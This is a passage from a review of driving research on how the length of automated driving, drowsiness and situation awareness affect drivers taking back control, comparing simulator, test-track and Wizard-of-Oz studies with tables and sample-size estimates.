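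Drivers with five minutes of automation crashed four times across the two drives, while drivers with 15 minutes never crashed. If the crash results justified a maximum period of automation, they would also justify a minimum, but it's hard to see why watching a film for ten more minutes would make anyone safer. The experiment also provides no evidence about a 30-minute limit, because it tested nothing between 15 and 45 minutes.

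Comparing shorter with longer periods gives a more plausible pattern. Four of the 26 people in the 5- and 15-minute groups crashed, against 10 of the 25 people in the 45- and 60-minute groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it does not show that long periods cause more crashes.

### How drivers steered and braked afterwards

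The measures of takeover quality showed even less sign of harm from long periods of automation. Only two of the five differed significantly between groups, and only on the first drive. These were the time and distance drivers took to return to the right-hand lane after pulling out. Drivers with five minutes of automation took 8.07 seconds and 214 metres on average, while those with 15 minutes took 4.40 seconds and 101 metres.

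That difference is between the two shortest periods, and it's unclear which group did better, because a driver passing a slow car may have good reason to stay out longer. The groups did not differ significantly in hard braking, which is easier to interpret.

These measures also leave out drives that ended in a crash. On the first attempt, this excluded three of 13 drives in the 45-minute group and none in the 15-minute group. The remaining drives may therefore make a long period of automation look safer than it was.

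Drivers' responses differed far more between the first and second drives than between short and long periods of automation. On the second drive, peak braking fell from 7.6 to 5.4 m/s², and drivers reached the furthest point of their swerve after 7.0 seconds instead of 11.2. Many had braked hard on the first drive and then hesitated before changing lane. On the second, they braked lightly and pulled out at speed, and drivers' paths became more alike.

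But crashes rose slightly, from six on the first drive to eight on the second. Drivers who responded seem to have manoeuvred better with practice, but some still didn't respond. Portron and colleagues concluded that unsupervised repetition was not enough to make these takeovers safe and suggested specific training. Their experiment covered two drives in one session, so it can't show how people adapt over weeks of use.

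### Twenty minutes, and other comparisons

Drivers in an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2017) also responded more slowly after 20 minutes of automation, but their acceleration and time to collision did not change, according to Portron and colleagues. This fits the results from the students' first drive in the static simulator, when they took longer to respond after long periods of automation but showed no consistent decline in braking or steering.

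Jarosch and Bengler (2019), in *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task?*, compared two studies in BMW's moving simulator that differed only in how long the automation ran, and got a less reassuring result. Three trained raters scored the takeovers from video rather than from steering or braking measurements. Duration seemed to affect the scores more than the non-driving task did. Most participants had problems with the takeovers, and individuals differed a great deal.

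Raters can notice hesitation or confusion that a braking measurement misses, so this may be evidence that takeover quality declines too. But it's weaker evidence than a single experiment would give, because the participants in two separate studies may differ in other ways.

Pipkorn and colleagues also report that earlier simulator experiments had mixed results. Longer automation led to slower responses, harder acceleration and more uncontrolled manoeuvres in some, but at least one showed no effect on driving. Their own test-track experiment, which compared 14 minutes of automation with 4.5, belongs with the evidence from real cars.

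In most of the cited simulator experiments, drivers approached a broken-down vehicle at over 100 km/h soon after the request to take back control. Drivers who respond late have less room for the manoeuvre, so they may brake hard even if their skills are intact. Giving drivers more time before the hazard appears would help to show whether long periods of automation affect anything besides how quickly they start to respond.

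The most consistent finding is therefore that drivers respond later after a long period of automated driving. The half-second and one-second estimates come from overlapping research teams, and from people watching films in simulators. There is too little evidence on steering, braking and crashes to show whether drivers who respond later also drive worse for reasons other than having less time.

### Does drowsiness explain the delay?

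Drowsiness is the most obvious possible explanation, since drivers sit still for an hour with little to do. Pan, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, reviewed 29 studies and found that drowsiness tends to increase with the duration and level of automation.

Automation also seems to make people tired sooner than manual driving does. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2019) compared the two in drivers who either drove for an hour or had slept less than five hours the night before. According to Portron and colleagues, signs of fatigue appeared earlier when the car drove itself. Some of the sleep-deprived drivers showed this more strongly and took longer to switch off the automation than the drivers on the long drive.

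This is one of the few comparisons with manual driving, and it suggests that an hour of automation has an effect that an hour of manual driving does not. It also suggests that sleep the night before can matter as much as the length of the drive. A well-rested driver may be in a better state after an hour than a tired one after ten minutes, which would make any effect of duration harder to detect in a small experiment.

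Drowsiness does not explain most of the crashes among the Marseille students. For each minute of video, an observer rated how drowsy the driver looked, from 0 for alert to 4 for extremely drowsy. The average peak rating rose with the length of the drive. But in the last minute before the request, only two of the drivers who went on to crash were extremely drowsy. One had been in automation for five minutes and the other for 45. Portron and colleagues describe the other drivers who crashed as completely absorbed in the film.

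Drivers' drowsiness ratings did not consistently peak at the takeover request. Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to a driver's state when the request comes, even if people get drowsier on average as the drive goes on. However, only one observer rated each recording, and an absorbed viewer and a mildly drowsy one can look alike, since both stare at the screen and hardly move.

### Bored, tired or absorbed

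Boredom, fatigue and absorption can all delay a takeover, but they need different remedies. A bored driver has too little to do and may start daydreaming, and something interesting can restore their attention. A tired driver is less able to respond, whatever is on the screen, and eventually needs rest. An absorbed driver may be wide awake but attending to something else, so a takeover request that is impossible to miss should help.

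Non-driving tasks can relieve boredom and drowsiness but absorb more of the driver's attention. In the studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed, people with such a task were less drowsy but took over less well, braking later and harder and leaving less time before a collision. A film could therefore keep a driver awake for the hour but make them miss the request to take over.

The balance may depend on age. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which tasks kept younger drivers alert without harming their takeovers. Among older drivers, the tasks made takeovers worse and had no effect on drowsiness, and middle-aged drivers fell in between. The students in the static simulator may therefore have had more to gain from the film than the older people likely to buy these cars. But Pan and colleagues say younger drivers get drowsy more easily, so a young sample could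 understate or overstate the harm of a long drive.

Absorption also needn't build up the way tiredness does. A viewer can become engrossed within minutes, lose interest and be drawn in again by the next scene. If absorption causes most missed requests, crashes should depend mainly on what the driver is doing when the request comes. The uneven crash counts fit this explanation better than they fit a steady decline, although an experiment this small could have produced uneven counts by chance.

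### Drivers who have just been asleep

A driver who falls asleep faces a separate problem called sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking just after waking. It can affect even someone who has slept enough, and it takes minutes to wear off, while a takeover request may give the driver only seconds to respond.

Pan and colleagues identify sleep inertia and time of day among the factors that influence takeovers. But few researchers have asked people to take over just after waking. Among the 36 simulator papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed, one experiment, by Wan and Wu, considered drivers who were asleep when an urgent request came.

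This is the experiment mentioned earlier in which crashes became very rare with time budgets above ten seconds. The tasks were napping, reading, texting, watching a video and playing a game. Soares and colleagues give the result for the experiment as a whole, so it doesn't show that ten seconds is enough for someone who has been asleep.

A short rest might also help. Soares and colleagues describe a fatigue experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, separate from the 20-minute study, that compared two conditions, one intended to tire drivers more than the other. Drivers took over about equally well in both. The researchers suggested that moments of relaxation, or even sleep, had revived drivers in the more tiring condition.

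Both findings can be true, because a nap can leave a driver groggy at first and more alert a little later. Its effect on the takeover depends on how long before the request the driver woke up. Experiments that compare drivers who rested with drivers who didn't would average over the two effects, and might find no difference even if a request during the nap was dangerous.

### How many drivers would settle it?

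The groups of 12 or 13 students were too small to reliably show anything but a large effect. Takeover times on the first drive had a standard deviation of about 1.3 seconds within each group. With that spread, a comparison of two groups this size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.4 seconds, nearly three times the half-second delay found in the moving simulator.

The number of drivers needed in each of two groups is roughly:

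n = 15.7 × s²/d²

Here, s is the standard deviation and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 15.7 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Halving d quadruples the number of drivers required. The table applies this method with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and uses a similar method for crash rates.

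| Difference to detect | Design | Total drivers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second in takeover time | Separate groups | about 54 |
| 0.5 seconds in takeover time | Separate groups | about 210 |
| 0.5 seconds in takeover time | Every driver tested after both durations, half in each order | about 55 |
| Crashes in 20 per cent of takeovers instead of 10 per cent | Separate groups | about 400 |

Testing everyone twice requires far fewer drivers because each person serves as their own comparison. The figure of 55 assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a driver's two takeover times. But drivers have already practised by their second takeover, while those whose cars seldom ask for help will be out of practice. An experiment in which 210 drivers each take over once would come closer to that situation. It would require about 125 hours of simulated automation if half the drivers had ten minutes each and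 the other half had an hour each.

Such an experiment could settle whether takeover times rise, at least for one kind of task and one kind of hazard. It would also need a group that drives by hand for an hour, to show how much of the delay comes from automation. Testing whether crashes rise would take about twice as many drivers. It would take even more if crash rates were lower than in the table, as they probably would be with emergency braking switched on.

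### Should cars break up long periods?

Bourrelly and colleagues found that drivers were drowsier and took over less well after an hour of automation than after ten minutes. They proposed splitting automation into several short periods, with the driver taking over between them, which they argued would prevent some of this. According to Soares and colleagues, the idea behind the proposal is that taking control seems to remove the tiredness that builds up when people have too little to do.

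The last ten minutes in the moving simulator are the most relevant evidence. By the final takeover request, drivers had spent a total of 80 minutes in automation, but the last automated period was only ten minutes long and followed a takeover. If performance depended on total time in automation, drivers should have done worst at this request. But this was also their third takeover, so practice may have made the short final period seem more beneficial than it was.

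Pan and colleagues offer separate support from a review of studies in which scheduled spells of manual driving helped people stay alert and resume steering sooner. The missing experiment would directly compare drivers who have an uninterrupted hour of automation with drivers who have the same amount in shorter periods, with both groups meeting the same hazard at the end. The second group would need to take over on a clear road between periods, and the first would need equal practice beforehand.

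Even if splitting makes drivers more alert, it also adds takeovers, and each carries some risk. Six ten-minute periods involve five more takeovers than a single hour. Suppose that a car makes an urgent request once every 50 hours, and that splitting cuts the chance of a crash at that request from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. These figures are only for illustration. Splitting would then prevent 0.0004 crashes per hour of automation:

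(0.04 − 0.02)/50 = 0.0004

Five extra takeovers would cancel out that benefit if each had more than a 1 in 12,500 chance of causing a crash. They could be much safer than that, because the car could request them on an empty stretch of road, give the driver plenty of time and keep driving if nobody responded. But the periods of manual driving would add risk too, so the case for splitting up the automated driving depends on how rare urgent requests are as well as how tired drivers get.

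Existing experiments don't justify a fixed limit of 10, 15 or 30 minutes on automated driving. Drivers differ too much, and a limit would remove much of the reason for buying the car. A system that detected drowsiness could prompt a tired driver to take over, or to stop and rest, without interrupting an alert one. It wouldn't help an alert driver absorbed in a film, but a car that showed the film on its own screen could stop playback as soon as it issued a takeover request.

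## How awareness of the road fades and how long it takes to return

A driver who looks up from a film sees the road at once, but needs several more seconds to work out where the other cars are and longer still to judge their speeds. Takeover time captures little of this process, so researchers also need to measure what a driver knows about the traffic at a given moment.

### Finding out what a driver knows

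One standard way to measure a driver's awareness is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask what was just there, such as whether a car was in the left lane and whether it was catching up. The researcher then scores the answers against the simulator's record. This tests knowledge directly, but it samples only a few moments of a drive and depends heavily on memory. A driver may know about a lorry well enough to avoid it but forget it by the fourth question. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, acknowledge these criticisms but cite several studies in which people with higher scores also did better at the task.

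Eye tracking can measure awareness without interrupting the drive, and it also works in real cars. It is better evidence of what drivers missed than of what they noticed, because a driver who never looked in the mirror can't have seen the car in it, while one who did look may still not have noticed it. Lu and colleagues' eye tracker showed which mirror a person was looking at, but not which car.

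Researchers can also test whether drivers anticipate a danger they can't see yet, known as a latent hazard. They might park a van just before a pedestrian crossing and record whether the driver glances at the spot where someone could step out. This tests the last part of Endsley's definition, predicting what will happen next, without relying on drivers' memory. But each scene gives only a yes or no, and a driver who doesn't glance there may have noticed the van and thought the risk was small.

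The easiest way to measure awareness is to ask drivers how well they understood the situation, but their answers may reflect confidence more than knowledge. When Lu and colleagues asked people whether they had had enough time to take in a traffic scene, those who said no did not reproduce the scene significantly worse than those who said yes.

### How monitoring fades

The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited suggests that Level 2 drivers will get worse at watching the road over time. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. As the drive went on, participants missed more hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they noticed. They detected 30 per cent fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out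 of driving?* (2018). The participants also found the task demanding and stressful.

The task was more like watching a radar screen than driving. In a follow-up study with nearly the same procedure, announced by Rice University (2019), 60 drivers with an average age of 20 travelled at 97 km/h along a straight road in fog. Every two or four seconds they passed a car waiting at a junction, which was visible for about a third of a second. About one car in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into their lane. Drivers had to press a button when they saw one, but they never steered or braked.

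In the follow-up, drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21 per cent over the 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). Detection dropped between the first ten minutes and the second, then did not change significantly. This fits older research. *Underload on the Road*, a 2021 review, reports that performance on vigilance tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off for the next 30 to 90. Leaving drowsiness aside, a driver supervising a car may therefore be nearly as inattentive after a quarter of an hour as after an hour.

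Some of the drop may reflect a growing reluctance to press the button rather than lost attention, since drivers also pressed it less often for cars that had stopped safely. Dangerous cars had been almost twice as common in the practice drive, and drivers may have needed a while to notice that they were now rarer.

The researchers wanted to know whether drivers miss hazards because watching the road is boring or because it is exhausting. An extra task might help a bored driver, while an exhausted one would need less to do. Drivers missed more hazards when cars came more often or appeared on an unpredictable side of the road, which the researchers took as evidence of exhaustion. But a harder task makes even a fresh person miss more. If exhaustion caused the decline, detection should have fallen more steeply over time in the harder conditions, and the researchers found no significant difference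 in how steeply it fell.

Other experiments have found a weaker decline. In *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, response times to hazards did not change significantly over time overall, but they rose slightly under partial automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving. This pattern is consistent with a small decline under automation.

None of these figures can be converted into a miss rate for real roads. The drivers in the fog met one or two dangerous cars a minute, while someone using a good Level 2 system might drive for months before meeting a hazard that the car fails to handle. On the other hand, a real hazard usually stays in view for much longer than a third of a second.

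It's also unclear whether giving up control by itself reduces awareness. Lu and colleagues cite one experiment in which people remembered dangerous cars better when driving than when riding as passengers. In another, people were slower to spot hazards when driving than when watching a video. Steering may direct attention to the traffic that matters, but it also uses up attention.

A Level 3 driver watching a film isn't monitoring the traffic at all, so what they last knew about it soon goes out of date. For example, a car travelling 9 km/h faster than theirs gains 50 metres in 20 seconds.

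### Rebuilding the picture

Lu and colleagues measured how quickly people can build this knowledge. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with views in the mirrors. The participants were aged 20 to 31 and mostly men. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. When the screen went black, they placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster than it or moving at the same speed.

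A three-second clip was enough for people to put cars in the right lanes, and longer clips did not help. People did not get significantly better at placing the right number of cars beyond 7 seconds, or at positioning them beyond 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip tested.

People have to find a car before they can track how it moves, which would explain this order. Participants' eye movements fit that explanation. Early in a clip, they divided their gaze about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. Later, they looked mostly at the road ahead and glanced at the mirrors less often.

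These times are not the minimum for a safe takeover. Participants had to remember every car, while a driver about to brake can ignore some of them. The speeds were also hard to judge, because no car was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own. Some differed by only 4.5 km/h, which changes the gap by less than 4 metres in three seconds. People would notice a car closing at 50 km/h much sooner.

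In other ways the experiment was easier than a takeover. Participants were already looking at the screen, with no tablet to put down and no car to control. The task also partly tested memory, and the researchers excluded two people for using their hands and fingers to keep track of the cars.

Drivers may be able to anticipate danger before they know every car's speed. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) returned control to drivers in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared, and compared them with people who had driven manually throughout. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as the manual drivers did.

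Many takeover experiments give drivers less than eight seconds. A driver with seven seconds may brake in time for a wreck but not think to look behind a parked van, and an experiment that tested only the wreck would count this as a good takeover. Even drivers given eight seconds may miss the hazard, since people driving by hand also miss some latent hazards.

### Hands on the wheel first

Drivers usually have their hands on the wheel well before they have looked around. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. Some drove by hand, some watched the road while the car drove, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The table shows how long it took 90 per cent of the Tetris players, the most distracted group, to complete each step.

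| Step | Time after the takeover request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers therefore probably drove by hand for several seconds before they first checked a mirror. The BMW employees in the 2013 experiment acted in the same order. Lu and colleagues report that those drivers looked away from their task after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and scanned the mirrors after about 3 seconds.

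Automation explains only part of the 12 to 15 seconds. The manual drivers received a warning at the same point and checked the mirror and speedometer at most about five seconds sooner than the Tetris players. Some of the Tetris players' delay also came from putting the tablet down. A late glance matters less for the manual drivers, though, because they had been driving all along and may already have known what was behind them.

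A driver who has just taken back control can steer straight while knowing almost nothing about the surrounding cars, because keeping a car in its lane is a practised skill that takes little conscious thought. Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, distinguish this basic control from tactical decisions, such as whether to brake or change lane, which require knowledge of the traffic. A car that treated hands on the wheel as proof that the driver was ready could hand over several seconds too early.

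### Forty seconds to settle

Drivers also need time to recover basic control. Pampel and colleagues report that in a 2014 simulator study by Merat and others, drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car after the automation ended, and steadied it sooner when they expected the handover. Lu and colleagues, citing this study and one from 1998, say this may take 20 or 40 seconds. Gaze can settle much faster: in another experiment that Pampel and colleagues describe, drivers coming from a secondary task searched the scene more erratically, but their eye movements steadied within a second.

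If drivers settle sooner when they know what is coming, a longer warning should help. Pampel and colleagues compared warnings of 5 and 50 seconds with 16 drivers, who each tried both warnings after playing Tetris and after watching the road. The car drove itself at 64 km/h in a motorway traffic jam, which cleared just before the handover, and there was no hazard to avoid. Drivers could not take over early, so everyone got the full warning. The researchers then recorded a minute of manual driving.

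After the long warning, drivers sped up sooner and averaged 103 km/h over the minute, compared with 98 km/h after the short one. The difference had mostly disappeared by the end of the minute. The researchers took the quicker acceleration as a sign that drivers had had time to see that the road was clear. I find this only partly convincing, since a driver who has been in control for a few seconds may be right to accelerate slowly. The drivers' gaze, a more direct sign of their awareness, did not differ significantly between the two warnings.

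Drivers who had been watching the road wandered in their lane at first, and after the short warning they took up to 25 seconds to steady their steering. Surprisingly, drivers who had been playing Tetris showed no clear settling period. The researchers suggest that the game may have kept people alert. The drivers watching the road may also have turned the wheel to try to end the automation themselves, which this simulator did not allow. If so, the experimental setup caused the wandering, rather than poor awareness. The study had only 16 drivers, so it's hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

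### Predicting whether a driver is ready

If a car could tell how aware a driver was of the road, it could give a poorly prepared driver more time. Liang and colleagues tested how much this information improves predictions of takeovers, using the 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers described earlier. They first trained XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to predict how each takeover would go from only the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of situation awareness and spare capacity from questionnaires and eye tracking. The table shows how far the predictions were from the true values on average.

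| Prediction | Driver characteristics only | With awareness | With spare capacity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button that ends automation | 0.50 s | 0.45 s | 0.48 s | 0.44 s |
| Time to look at the road | 0.53 s | 0.46 s | 0.54 s | 0.47 s |
| Takeover time | 1.01 s | 0.95 s | 0.90 s | 0.88 s |
| Driver's worry about an accident, from 1 to 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

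Including drivers' awareness of the road in the model improved its predictions of their first, almost reflexive actions by about a tenth. It helped less with predicting takeover time, and made no significant difference once the model included measures of spare capacity. Even the best model's predictions of takeover time were off by nearly 0.9 seconds on average, in an experiment that gave drivers seven seconds to take over.

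Spare capacity seems to predict drivers' own view of the takeover much better. Including it cut the error in predicting their worry about an accident by a quarter. However, drivers rated their capacity and their worry in the same questionnaire, so someone who felt shaken afterwards would probably have answered both negatively. Neither awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved predictions of whether drivers felt they had enough time.

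A car could not use this model as it stands, because the model relies on questionnaires that drivers filled in after the takeover. The eye-tracking data also continued until the end of the lane change, so some of it came after the actions the model was predicting. The best single predictor of how soon drivers looked at the road was a measure of their glances at the road, so the predictor and the outcome were nearly the same thing.

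*Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* takes a simpler approach, predicting awareness from the time since the transition. The researchers checked their model against data from people watching animated traffic clips. For monitoring drivers live, they suggest counting fixations per second, or how often the eyes come to rest on something, which a car with a camera could do. But when Lu and colleagues compared individuals, people who glanced at the mirrors more often were not significantly better at placing the cars. They had usable eye-tracking data from only 21 people, enough to detect a fairly strong relationship but not a modest one.

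Sensors on the body and head are another option. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded heart rate, sweating and activity at the front of the brain while drivers in a simulator took over from a semi-automated car. Before the takeover, drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or had no other task. They then encountered either a pedestrian or a crash. The type of hazard affected the takeovers most. Drivers made longer, more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians and faster, steadier ones for crashes. The tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car, and less consistent effects on the body and brain readings. A readiness score based only on the driver would therefore leave out the type of hazard, which was the biggest influence in this experiment.

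### When awareness does not decide the outcome

Drivers sometimes respond well to a hazard while knowing very little about the scene. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene, sometimes with a hazard in it. The time spent looking away did not affect how often or how quickly people detected an imminent hazard. The researchers think that a danger straight ahead captures attention automatically, even when the driver has no deeper understanding of the scene.

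Kuehn and colleagues also found that drivers coming out of automation braked for a critical event as promptly as manual drivers did, despite checking their mirrors late. Collisions and other critical situations were about as common in both groups. Braking for an obstacle ahead takes little knowledge of the surrounding traffic, much less than a lane change does, so an experiment that drivers can pass by braking is a poor test of whether awareness matters.

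Watching the road doesn't guarantee a good response either. In *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (2022), Gallouin, Wang and colleagues tested 40 drivers in four conditions. Each drive lasted two to four minutes and ended in an emergency, with an average of 4.2 seconds to respond. The percentages below are approximate because the researchers lost the data from 10 of the 640 takeovers.

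| Before the emergency | Takeover request | Collisions | Share of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | No | 48 | about 30% |
| Watching the road | Yes | 24 | about 15% |
| Playing a word game on a tablet | Yes | 27 | about 17% |
| Lying back with eyes closed | Yes | 40 | about 25% |

Drivers who watched the road but got no request to take over crashed twice as often as those who watched and got one. They also crashed more often than drivers who had been playing a game. Among drivers who got a request, those watching the road had only three fewer collisions than those playing. Drivers who were lying back crashed more, but they also had further to reach for the controls, so their extra collisions may not come from poor awareness.

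Gallouin and colleagues suggest that drivers neglect monitoring when they have no alert to back them up. The drives were too short to produce much of the decline that Greenlee and colleagues found, and drivers could soon have learned that each drive ended in an emergency. Some may have seen the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it. The next section discusses this possibility and describes drivers who saw a hazard on a test track but still crashed.

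The 48 collisions do not by themselves show that those drivers had lost situation awareness. Drawing that conclusion without separate evidence would be the same circular reasoning as with being out of the loop. It would also ignore the missing request, which was the only planned difference between those drives and the ones with half as many collisions. Pampel and colleagues note that people have often blamed accidents on one person's loss of awareness, and that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker criticised this in 2015 as too limiting. They also cite an analysis of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The official investigation found that the crew had initially been unaware of the aircraft's state, but according to the analysis, the whole system had lost awareness, beginning with the aircraft's own equipment.

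Experiments like the one by Samuel and colleagues avoid the circular reasoning because they measured whether drivers detected the hazard, instead of inferring this from a crash. They also set how long drivers had control before the hazard.

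## Do the results hold in real cars? Test-track and road studies

Nearly all the takeovers described so far happened in simulators. Drivers in real cars have mostly done better than those experiments suggest, provided they received a request to take over and had time to prepare. Without a request, more than a quarter of the drivers in one test-track study hit an obstacle in their lane.

### Why a simulator can mislead

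Drivers judge how hard they are braking or turning partly by feeling the car move. A static simulator gives no sense of motion and a moving one only imitates it, so people may brake or swerve harder than they would in a car. People in a simulator also know that a crash won't hurt them, which could make them slower to respond.

The design of the experiments can also mislead. In most simulator experiments, researchers issue the takeover request just as the hazard appears. Someone driving by hand can respond at once, but someone coming out of automation must first find the wheel and pedals, so the time they need to get ready is counted as worse driving. Using a real car doesn't solve this problem, but researchers could avoid it, even in a simulator, by issuing the request earlier.

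Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, distinguish absolute validity, where an effect is the same size in the simulator as on the road, from relative validity, where it goes in the same direction or has a similar relative size. A simulator with only relative validity could still be useful for showing that handheld devices delay takeovers, but engineers couldn't use it to work out how many seconds to allow for a takeover.

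### A car with a hidden driver

Unfinished automation is too dangerous for ordinary drivers to use, so researchers often use a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, in which a person simulates the automation. The Volvo XC90 that Pipkorn and colleagues used had a second steering wheel in front of the middle back seat. When the participant pressed two buttons on the front steering wheel, a voice announced that the autopilot was active and the dashboard display changed. The person in the back then drove until the participant pressed the buttons again.

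A person can't drive as precisely and consistently as a machine. *Do you trust me?*, another Wizard-of-Oz study, reduced this problem by leaving the speed to the car's cruise control while a hidden experimenter steered. The same experimenter steered for every participant, but the paper acknowledges that he or she may not have imitated automation perfectly throughout. Participants in these cars may also feel safer than they would alone, especially if they believe the person in the back is a safety driver.

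### Fourteen minutes of automation, then a lane of cones

Pipkorn and colleagues recruited 18 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving, and analysed data from 17 of them. The participants, aged 29 to 63, followed a robot-controlled car on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The simulated system was a traffic-jam pilot, which works only at low speeds behind another vehicle. While it was on, the participants played a game on a tablet fixed to the dashboard.

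The hazard was a mock road-work zone with 12 cones that drivers had to steer between. Everyone drove through it four times. The first two runs were manual, one for practice and then one as a baseline. The other two came after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation, and about half the participants had the longer period first.

Before each of these last two runs, the lead car sped up beyond the system's limit, which triggered a takeover request. The driver heard a tone, felt the seat belt tighten and saw a message, and then had six seconds to press the buttons. The lead car hid the cones until it changed lane five to seven seconds after the request, when the participant's car was about four seconds from the first cone. The full time budget was therefore 9 to 11 seconds.

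All the drivers switched off the automation well before reaching the cones, and none crashed. Most had looked up and put their hands on the wheel within two seconds. The table gives the averages, with speeds converted to km/h.

| Measure | Manual driving | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
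| Top speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Peak acceleration along the road | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

The differences from manual driving were small. Peak accelerations were about 1.2 to 1.4 times as high after automation, compared with two to three times as high for the BMW employees in the 2013 simulator experiment. Sideways accelerations were also far below the roughly 4 m/s² that marks an evasive manoeuvre.

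Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers slowed a little while they felt for the accelerator, then sped up to catch the lead car. A faster car needs sharper steering to get through the same cones. The higher speed could therefore explain the higher accelerations without any loss of skill, although the experiment can't rule out a slight loss.

Drivers started steering earlier after automation than in manual driving, which the researchers did not expect. But drivers always did the manual baseline on their second run through the cones and the runs after automation on their third and fourth. Practice could have made them steer sooner and go faster, and it could also have hidden a small harm from automation.

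### A delay that may come from the buttons

Takeovers were an estimated 0.52 seconds slower after the longer period of automation, which lasted 14 minutes. However, four drivers released the buttons too early and had to try again, all after the longer period. Without those four takeovers, the average for that period falls from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds, only about 0.2 seconds above the average for the shorter one. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore attribute the delay more to the controls than to tiredness or fading vigilance.

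They suggest that drivers may have forgotten the procedure, or become so absorbed in the game that they clicked the buttons as they would with ordinary cruise control. In either case, a longer period of automation could have contributed to the mistake, so leaving these drivers out may remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. All four cases could also have followed the longer period by chance, which would happen about one time in sixteen if the mistake was equally likely after either period. Letting drivers take over by steering or braking would probably prevent most such mistakes.

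### Realism or an early request?

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been milder on the test track because a real car gives drivers the motion and steering forces they are used to, and because these drivers got the request to take back control before they could see the hazard.

The timing alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose the cones come into view four seconds before the car reaches them, and the driver takes 3.5 seconds to switch off the automation. If the request comes ten seconds before the cones, the driver has control 6.5 seconds before reaching them, which is 2.5 seconds before they come into view. If the request comes only when the cones appear, the same driver has half a second left to steer and would seem to drive much worse, despite having the same skills.

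A later experiment supports this explanation. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) compared requests issued 18 and 9 seconds before a possible collision, again with a lead car that changed lane. Drivers responded more safely after the earlier request. Only the timing of the request differed, so greater realism can't explain the result.

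Pipkorn and colleagues think that simulators probably exaggerate the effects of automation, but they knew of no experiment that had compared driving after a takeover in simulators and real cars. They propose running the same procedure in a simulator and on a track. The cones were also an easier test than a wrecked car at 120 km/h, because drivers had already practised and had no other traffic to consider. None of the 34 runs after automation ended in a crash, but with so few runs, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

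### Fourteen minutes is not long

The small effect of duration on the track is compatible with the results of the hour-long simulator drives. Pipkorn and colleagues note that Feldhütter and colleagues' 20-minute experiment gave a similar result, with takeover times only 0.1 seconds longer after the longer period. The studies that reported worse performance used much longer periods. Jarosch and Bengler compared 25 minutes with 50, and Bourrelly and colleagues tested an hour.

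If tiredness causes the harm, 14 minutes may be too short to make drivers very tired. But drivers had probably lost track of the road after either period, so the test-track result suggests that they can regain awareness before an easy manoeuvre if they get an early request to take over. The result does not show how well they would do after an hour.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

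Drivers on the same test track did much worse when they had to supervise the car and decide for themselves when to step in. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees. The automation followed a lead car almost perfectly for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. Drivers could glimpse it more than ten seconds ahead as they came through a curve, but the lead car then hid it until they were about three seconds away.

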